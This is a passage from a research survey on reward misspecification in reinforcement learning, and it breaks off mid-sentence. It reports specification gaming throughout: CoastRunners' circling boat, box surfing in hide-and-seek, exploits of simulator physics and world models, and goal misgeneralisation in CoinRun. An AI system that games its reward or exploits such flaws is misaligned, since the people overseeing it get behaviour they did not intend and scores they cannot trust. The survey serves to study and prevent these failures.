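A reward with no added steps can fail too. Lehman and colleagues' collection of stories about evolutionary search describes how Karl Sims evolved the bodies and movements of simulated creatures together in the 1990s. He scored the creatures by how fast they travelled, hoping they would walk or crawl. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to get a little farther. A tall body gains speed from falling without coordinated limbs, and a short trial ends before the creature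 has to do anything else. The remedy was to let each creature fall and settle before scoring started.

The best-known case is a boat in the computer game CoastRunners. As Dharna and colleagues recount, OpenAI's researchers used the game's score to reward a learner, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The score also includes points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

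The boat resembles the bicycle that rode in circles, since both could collect the same reward repeatedly without making progress. Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon or with the targets laid out differently. Because this kind of flaw depends on the surroundings, a designer can't find it by reading the reward alone.

### How often designers write flawed rewards

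Two groups of researchers have studied samples of rewards instead of collecting failures. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward. Ninety-two per cent had used trial and error, which meant writing a reward, training a policy, watching what it did and adjusting the reward.

The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a simple task. More than half were doctoral students, and all came from four US research universities. The learner moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The designer sets the reward by choosing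 four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The obvious reward is 1 whenever the learner isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available learning program could have learned from it, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward anyway. Of all the participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward that failed to express the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under that reward did worse than the best policy under the obvious one. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, compared with only 47 per cent when they were as far apart as possible.

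One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The learner earns 0.3 on most steps without ever eating. If it walked to the food, it might become thirsty and get −1 on each step of a long walk back. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the participants chose their reward values by ranking how good each state was. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the learner maximises the total.

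This was one artificial task, and many of the participants were students with limited time. A professional team would have more time to notice a learner that never leaves the water. But the task was also much simpler than most robotics problems, and the designers knew exactly what counted as success.

Published work has similar flaws. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. Thirteen clearly used shaped rewards, which guide the car's behavior, for example by encouraging it to stay near the middle of its lane or discouraging it from changing lanes. This guidance is usually sound, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

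Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail. For nine, they could work out the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed got the higher return.

It is easy to reward the wrong behaviour by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses *C* points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − *C* and a parked car earns 0, so the crash scores higher whenever *C* is below 5. Raising *C* to 100 makes parking score higher than that crash, but driving still beats parking for any car that averages more than 100 kilometres between collisions. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Even under the strictest one, driving scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often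 as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, which we shouldn't judge by the standards of real roads.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. A large penalty may teach a car that still drives badly to stay parked, just as a penalty for effort can keep an arm from moving its cube. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving improves.

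These results are about the rewards, but a car trained with a lenient reward may still drive fairly safely, because a crash usually ends the trip and the car can't earn any more. Knox and colleagues also object to the terms reward hacking and specification gaming, because both imply that the learner is at fault when it correctly maximises a flawed reward. The objection is fair, though both terms are now standard.

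### When improving a proxy can do harm

Designers nearly always use proxies, so it would help to know which ones are safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a definition. Let *J*<sub>1</sub> be a policy's expected return under the true reward and *J*<sub>2</sub> its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

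$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from policy π′ to policy π then improves the proxy but worsens the true result. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value to the owner and a value in the proxy, and the robot's score is the sum over the rooms it cleans. The table lists values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

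| True values | Proxy values | A pair ranked in opposite orders | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1); bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5); kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) | Yes |

In the first two rows, the proxy leaves something out. This is safe if the things it leaves out, taken together, matter no more than any single thing it includes. In the last two rows, the proxy ignores differences in value between rooms, which is safe only if those differences are small. Even with the first proxy, which is unhackable, the robot may never clean the kitchen, because the definition guarantees only that an improvement in the proxy score never makes the true result worse.

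Even this guarantee fails if the robot can act partly at random, as policies usually do during training. Under the first proxy, a robot that cleans the attic half of the time and the kitchen every time has an average proxy score of 0.5 and an average true score of 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, its proxy score rises to 0.6 but its true score falls to 0.6.

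Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assume a finite number of states, all reachable, a finite number of actions (at least two), and standard Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step. If the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, and the true reward scores at least some policies differently, then an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Potential-based shaping produces a proxy of the second kind, because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

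A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two reward functions are therefore like two slopes over the same ground. Unless both rise in exactly the same direction, some direction leads up one and down the other. A policy that can vary its probabilities freely can always take a small step in that direction, which raises its return under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

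The problem remains even if the robot is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. The result changes if the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, such as cleaning a room or not cleaning it. As long as at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always some useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true objective.

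The theorem shows that an imperfect proxy comes with no general guarantee, but not how often training will do harm or how much. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The definition also counts policies that do a great deal of good while scoring badly on the proxy. A dishwashing robot might in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but it won't come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

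### Leaving out something people value

The size of the harm depends partly on what the objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. These things compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.

In their example, a website recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Space and attention are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. The figures below are illustrative, and none of the quantities can fall below zero.

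| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Designers who checked only halfway through would conclude that the objective was working well.

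Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles in a final state, everything the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. This may be harmless if that value is tolerable. Their second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if something left out can fall far enough and if, for every level of true value, the achievable states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that gains elsewhere cannot make up for unlimited losses in what the objective leaves out. Without that condition, the result fails for some incomplete objective.

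A robot arm working on a pegboard can do only limited harm with an incomplete objective, because the worst outcome is perhaps a broken board and a broken arm. A robot that cares for people can do far more damage. In the model, the robot also pursues its objective as far as the limits allow, whereas actual training often stops well short of the best policy. A robot that learns imperfectly may therefore be safer with a flawed objective than one that learns very well.

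### Whether better learners exploit more flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how policies of differing ability perform when trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, restrictions during an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They trained policies on each flawed reward and also measured the true reward. They varied ability mainly by changing the size of the policy network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the setting. In some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

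Greater ability lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly, and the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size.

In one example, a car has to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the traffic a little. Larger networks kept the average speed higher by stopping the car on the slip road and leaving it there, so the cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down.

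Suppose there are ten cars and the reward is their average speed. If one car merges and all ten travel at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If the merging car stops and the other nine travel at 24, the average rises to 21.6, but the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. The larger networks controlled the car more precisely, but because the reward was flawed, that precision led to the wrong result.

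In the other four cases, the true reward did not fall. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. More capable learners therefore do better with some flawed rewards, presumably because the behavior those rewards encourage also serves the real aim.

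Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. None of their settings involved a robot arm or a walking robot. The sudden changes are probably the most useful finding for engineers, since they would have been hard to predict from a trend measured on small networks.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a robot's reward, receives reports on the resulting behaviour and revises the reward. The paper hypothesises that stronger systems of this kind will widen the gap between a robot's score and natural behaviour unless the objective includes natural behaviour, but it did not compare weaker language models with stronger ones. The claim that more capable learners exploit more flaws is therefore plausible for physical robots, but most of the direct evidence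 comes from simulated traffic and games.

### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

A policy can also fail when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, as the designers intended. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

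The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the objective during training.

The expected return *J* is an average over the situations that come up in training. In those levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same return, so changing the size of the reward would not have favoured either one. Varying the coin's position does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the policy became much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread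 over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

A success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, an agent trained in the usual way reached the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, which looks like partial success. A simple comparison agent reached it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lies in its path. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided hazards, and reports that it ran past the coin without seeking it out.

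If the hole were always on the right of the training board, a peg-inserting robot could learn to move right instead of finding the hole. Varying the hole's position during training would help, but rewriting the reward would not.

### Whether testing removes the flaws

An engineer might reply that these are ordinary software bugs, mistakes in the reward that people find through testing and then fix.

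Designers have often been able to correct or avoid such solutions. The flipped brick came from a wrong reference point, which Popov and colleagues found and corrected. Dharna and colleagues describe a learner playing Pokémon Red that was rewarded for seeing new screens. It stood in the first town watching the animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly different images. After its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, it began to explore the rest of the map. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the self-driving research they reviewed and think that trial and error had probably removed them. Skalse and colleagues, despite their theorem, acknowledge that with some care people have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

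But a test covers only the conditions in which it is run. In the food and water task, most of the rewards worked when the corners were close together, so a designer who tested that arrangement would have had no reason to look further. Choosing the tests that look hardest may not help. In one example from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A method that chose test scenes by how much they would reveal about the reward did better than methods that chose them at random or by apparent difficulty.

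People who choose a reward by trial and error are also testing it with one particular learner. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for the food and water task using the same learning program with different settings. Changing the discount factor produced almost unrelated rankings of the rewards, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With one reward, the learner averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

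The participants' designs had the same weakness. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest arrangement. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard learning programs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers also train their final policy for longer than the ones they tested. If so, a reward can work in every test and fail later because longer training has made the learner better at maximising it. Pan and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they enlarged their networks.

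The problem is most difficult when the test has the same flaw as the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined HumanoidBench, a standard set of tasks for simulated humanoids that comes with its own rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward. These nine made the robots flail as they moved, and human raters judged all of them unnatural.

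To check that this was not an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot. Both earned a comparable reward, so a team that judged walking by these benchmark scores would have approved them.

In another simulated task from the same study, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the main reward but once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Its separate score for what people prefer was low, so the benchmark included a measurement that could have exposed the problem. The force would have been hard to see on video. People's judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated only weakly with the benchmark scores on humanoid and care tasks (0.26 and 0.36), compared with 0.78 on simpler manipulation tasks.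 Only two people, both co-authors of the paper, rated the clips, but the findings about the hopping robot and the excessive force do not depend on their ratings.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that flawed rewards are a fundamental problem and not merely the result of poor engineering. It compares rewards to contracts, which cannot cover everything that might happen. People working under a contract also know what their community regards as wrong, and they usually take that into account in situations the contract doesn't cover. A robot that has only its reward lacks this knowledge. This is an argument by analogy rather than a measurement, but it explains why a designer can correct every flaw found so far and still have an incomplete objective.

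Testing seems to catch these flaws well when the task is narrow, the failure is visible and the robot will later work in similar conditions. For example, a tester would easily notice an arm flipping a brick instead of stacking it. Testing is less reliable when nobody measures the harm, such as the force on a patient's arm, or when the harm appears only with a better learner or in an unfamiliar setting. No study here measures what proportion of flaws survive ordinary testing.

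Fixing one flaw may also lead the search to another. In a set of combat exercises based on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded a team of learners for damaging enemy units. Some of these units had shields that recovered over time, and the learners let the shields recover so they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers prevented this, the learners found a way to break the simulator.

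## Solutions that exploit the simulator or the surroundings

In experiments without shaped rewards, the StarCraft learners' results kept improving, and the researchers assumed that the teams were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the units had run outside the area in which the learners controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player had taken over the fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, according to Dharna and colleagues.

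The objective, winning the battle, was sound, but the world where the learners trained was flawed because it allowed a way of winning that nobody had considered. Designers leave many limits unwritten because people take them for granted, but a limit affects a learner only if somebody has built it in or the physical surroundings impose it.

### Surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents can move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place. The hiders earn 1 point whenever all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point whenever a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' reward is the reverse. The hiders get a head start, during which nobody scores. The playground contains boxes, ramps and walls, but the agents earn no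 points for using them.

In early versions the playground had no edges. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever, so they always won. This broke no law of physics, but the researchers had not specified where the game ended. They then enclosed the playground and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

Training produced the kind of methods Baker and colleagues had hoped for. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. After about 100 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and after about 110 million, the hiders began to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before hiding. They expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box and ride it to the fort.

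An agent can ride a box around because a command to move applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing the box ties the agent to it, so the box moves with the agent. A person standing on a box can't do this, because they can only push against the box, and if they are also holding on to it, the forces cancel. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

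The hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which sent them through the wall. This worked because of how the physics program, MuJoCo, handles contact. To save computing time, many simulators treat a contact as a stiff spring and check for collisions only at intervals, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. A spring gives way if pushed hard enough, which is presumably how the ramps got through.

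OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that its agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Whether box surfing counts as a failure depends on the game's purpose. It is at least as ingenious as building forts if the game is just play in an imaginary world, but it is useless as training for a robot because no real machine could do it.

### The rule that kept a humanoid on its feet

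In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) searched for fast forward gaits for a simulated humanoid. Like the search that found the six-legged robot's elbow walk, theirs looked for one in every category of foot contact. One of the gaits it found was a jump in which the left foot touched the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

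Training programs for walking robots usually end an episode when the body drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from lowering the estimated value of the good steps before it. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed this rule to see what would happen. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. The humanoid fell over and learned to propel itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet rarely touching the ground.

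Removing the height rule changed neither the reward for speed nor the physics. Earlier humanoids had stayed upright partly because a fall ended the episode, so they could earn no more reward. Someone who read only the reward could easily conclude that rewarding speed is enough to produce walking, then copy that reward into a program without the height rule and get a robot that slides.

The rule also excludes behaviour that some designers want. A robot has to spend time on the ground to learn how to get up, so *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) omitted the rule and ended an episode only if the robot's joints or body moved too fast.

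Dharna and colleagues count the sliding humanoid among the learners that exploited bugs in a physics program. It seems a less clear case than box surfing, because a real humanoid might well be able to slide across a smooth floor, though with some damage to its casing. They report no test on a real robot.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

Training on real hardware avoids a simulator's false physics, but it can introduce other loopholes. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. An evolutionary search used programmable switches to connect ten transistors in different ways, and a computer tested each physical circuit. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set an oscillator's timing, but the researchers left capacitors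 out.

For any signal above 60 cycles a second, a circuit's score was

$$a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}}-\lvert f_{\text{target}}-f\rvert\right)$$

*a* is the signal's strength, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements, so it equals 1 if the signal is steady. The part in brackets is largest when the frequency is on target. Below 60 cycles a second, only the strength counted. Random connections between transistors hardly ever oscillate, so the researchers had to reward any strong signal, even noise, to give the search something to start from.

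Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were working as radio receivers. The printed tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The radio signal stayed steady for about as long as the 20 measurements took, which was 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

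The loophole existed partly because the score rewarded noise and each circuit's test was so brief. It also depended on the computers in the room, just as the boat's circling depended on the lagoon.

Other evolved circuits depended on the laboratory in stranger ways. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as a path to earth. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

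Physical testing won't expose a robot's reliance on a quirk of its surroundings unless the surroundings change. For example, a robot that learns on one real pegboard might come to rely on a loose screw in that board, and further tests on the same board would not reveal the problem.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because the search had produced a sensor that nobody had designed. They argue that producing a new sensor this way would be practically impossible in simulation, where the programmer has to decide in advance which features of the world can affect the circuit. Because of that restriction, a simulated robot can't be disrupted by stray radio waves or find a good use for them.

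### Which tricks survive on a real robot

A policy that relied on surfing on boxes would fail as soon as somebody tried it on a real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, meaning all the differences between a simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is how differently one policy performs in the two:

$$G(\pi)=\lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\rvert$$

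The gap between results in simulation and on the real robot can vary greatly between tasks. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, it was 2 percentage points for the gear (96 per cent in simulation with camera images, 94 on the real robot) but 51 for the nut (89 and 38).

A simulator can be inaccurate in many ways without causing a large gap between simulated and real performance, as long as the policy doesn't rely on the inaccuracies. But training selects methods by their simulated scores, so it favours methods that benefit from those inaccuracies. For example, if carrying a part to its hole succeeds 80 per cent of the time in both simulation and reality, while flinging it succeeds 95 per cent of the time in simulation and never in reality, training will select flinging.

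The mistake then shows up on the real robot, but only after training is finished, and the designers still don't have a policy that carries the part. They have to find the fault, correct it and train again. By then the robot may have damaged something, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such policies can endanger people nearby. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) mentions a navigation policy that became nearly perfect in simulation after 2.5 billion frames of experience but did not transfer to the real world.

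Testing on a real robot is also an imperfect way to screen out undesirable methods. Those that rely on real physics will still work, and good methods can fail. OmniReset's method of flipping the drawer, for example, may be sound even though it usually failed on the real robot.

Simulators can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that put a can down correctly, after which the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single simulation step, though no part of the robot was touching it. The benchmark counted this as the policy's failure. If the task had been to throw the can as far as possible, training might have reinforced whatever set off the jump.

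### Making false physics harder to exploit

Simulators often assume that a motor instantly produces exactly the force requested. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real motors respond late, have play in their gears and lose strength as the battery voltage drops. A policy trained with perfect motors may depend on corrections that the real robot can't make in time.

Engineers measure the robot's motors and adjust the simulator to match. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), researchers sent smoothly oscillating commands to each joint of a robot arm and hand and recorded the movement. They then ran the same commands in simulation and adjusted each joint's stiffness and damping until the movements matched. If no values give a good match, a neural network trained on recordings of the motor can replace the simulator's motor equations. He and Xu describe how researchers did this for ANYmal, a four-legged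 robot. Its policies worked on the real machine without further training, and it could get up after a fall.

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead adds a controller that makes the real motor respond like the simulated one.

Limits on speed and torque, like those in AlphaNIST, rule out methods that would need an impossibly strong or fast robot. A fixed limit is safer here than a penalty, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. Designers can also make the robot move slowly so that delays and errors in the simulated forces matter less, but this gives up some of the speed that made learning attractive. No limit on the motors would have prevented box surfing, because the force that moved the agents was of a permitted size but had no physical source.

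A third countermeasure, domain randomisation, is to train one policy in many simulators that differ in friction, mass, delay and so on. If ξ stands for one combination of these settings and *p*(ξ) for how often it comes up, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Suppose flinging the part works only within a narrow range of friction, found in a tenth of the simulators. Even if flinging succeeds 95 per cent of the time in those simulators, its overall success rate is 9.5 per cent. Carrying the part succeeds 80 per cent of the time in every simulator, so training now favours carrying.

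This helps only with errors that differ from one simulator to the next. *Physical AI* notes that a policy learns to handle variation only in the settings its designers chose to vary. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms and the numbers of agents, boxes and other objects, but the movement rule was the same in every game, so box surfing worked in all of them. When they reduced the variation, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy, so varied surroundings had evidently helped them find new methods, including the physically impossible box surfing.

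Randomising the simulator's physics can't fully replace measurement. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then varied only what they were still unsure about. Too much variation also makes policies cautious, so a robot trained on everything from ice to rubber may walk on carpet as if it could slip.

It also helps to look for the errors directly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* describes a program that records every physics step and flags any object that leaves a contact faster than gravity or the robot's push can explain. Another check is to replay a real robot's commands in the simulator and compare the results. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that the outcomes mostly matched, but that its simulator slightly overestimated success when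 the robot packed toys. Replay covers only situations the real robot has been in, and an exploit may depend on one it has never reached.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Accurate physics simulations of cloth, rope or a crowded kitchen are difficult to write, so some researchers instead train a neural network on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. They can then train a policy inside the predictions of this network, which is called a world model.

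In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on the computer game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. One network compressed each image, a second predicted what would come next, and a small policy learned to play entirely within the predictions. According to their account, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, in some runs the policy moved so that the predicted monsters never fired, and if a fireball began to form, the policy's movements made it disappear. Nothing like this happens in the real game. The policy could also read the predicting network's internal state, much as if a player could look into the game's memory.

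Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a policy can exploit a learned model's errors by going to situations unlike those in the recordings, where the predictions are wrong. This makes learned simulators harder to repair than hand-coded ones. A programmer who discovers box surfing can rewrite the rule for movement, but a world model has no such rule, and its errors may appear in any situation the recordings barely cover.

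*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots that learn from a video-generating world model. In its example, a grasp succeeds in the predicted video but fails in reality. If training rewards the predicted success, the robot learns to use the failing grasp more often.

Two things make such errors worse. The model bases each prediction on its previous ones, so mistakes accumulate. If each prediction had a 98 per cent chance of being good enough, all the predictions in a run of 50 would be good enough about 36 per cent of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup>), compared with about 82 per cent for a run of 10. Training also gradually moves the policy away from the behaviour in the recordings.

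Jiang and colleagues address the first problem by starting some predicted episodes just before a critical moment, such as a grasp the policy has been getting wrong. They address the second by stopping partway, recording the improved policy at work and retraining the world model on the new recordings.

They tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, using an ordinary simulator in place of reality. They started with a vision-language-action model trained to imitate one demonstration per task. Each practice method could then use up to 2,500 episodes outside the world model for each group of tasks. The success rates were as follows.

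| Practice | All tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Directly in the tasks | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| In an earlier world model | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| In Jiang and colleagues' world model | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The earlier world model did not improve results on the longest tasks, as one would expect if its errors accumulated. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on several real robots.

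World models tend to predict success too often, probably because people mostly record robots doing things correctly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Happy Path* that the predictions become unreliable when a grasp is misaligned or an object slips. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias and tried to correct it. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then carried out the altered actions to see which failed, and trained existing world models on the results.

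On one group of LIBERO tasks, a model trained only on the usual data gave a favourable score to 80 per cent of the action sequences that failed. Four corrected models did so for between 30 and 43 per cent. In tests with a physical arm, the share of failures that the model predicted would look like successes fell from 90 to 33 per cent.

A model can also wrongly favour few failures by being pessimistic about everything. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the model wrongly favoured only 2.5 per cent of failures, with or without the correction, but it also rejected about 99 per cent of successes. Even on the tasks where the correction worked best, one model mistook 38 per cent of successes for failures after correction, up from 31 per cent. Xu and colleagues therefore judge a model by how well it separates successes from failures.

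Training a policy in a learned world model can reinforce behavior that exploits the model's errors to earn reward, so comparing predicted videos with recorded ones is not a sufficient test of the model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether policies can exploit the model and whether the model's ranking of policies matches their ranking in real trials.

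The most direct test is to train policies in two versions of a world model and run them on a real robot. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) compared a world model with a version corrected using simulated examples of how different actions from the same starting point turn out. Each policy had 50 real trials in each of four scenes, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Policies trained in the original model succeeded 46 per cent of the time, and those trained in the corrected one succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time. The gain was largest in a two-step task with a cup and a banana, where success rose from 14 to 62 per cent.

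## Objectives given as words, examples or human judgements

Most people could tell from a short video whether a room is tidy or a backflip looks good, but no instrument can measure these things the way a simulator can check whether a peg is within a millimetre of its final position. To train a robot on such a task, designers have to turn human judgement into a reward. They can ask people to compare attempts, collect examples of the finished state, have a language model write the reward from a description, or have a model that handles both images and text score videos of the robot's attempts. Each method produces a proxy that the robot may satisfy without doing what people want.

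### Requests that select a demonstrated method

Someone who asks a robot to put a can beside a pot has stated an objective in words, but the robot may still copy a method that people showed it. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers train vision-language-action models mainly by imitation. The words then help select among movements the model learned from demonstrations. If every demonstration shows a robot grasping the can, a robot trained on them will probably grasp it too. The can-pushing robot described earlier started pushing only after it practised with a reward for where the can ended up.

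A request leaves a robot free to find its own method only if training rewards any behaviour that fulfils the request. This requires a way to check whether an attempt has fulfilled it.

### Choosing between two clips

People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one consistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. As the robot's behaviour changes, people compare new clips, and the reward model learns from those comparisons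 too.

The reward model gives a number *r̂* to each moment of a clip, based on what the robot observes (*o*) and does (*a*). If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the totals for the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

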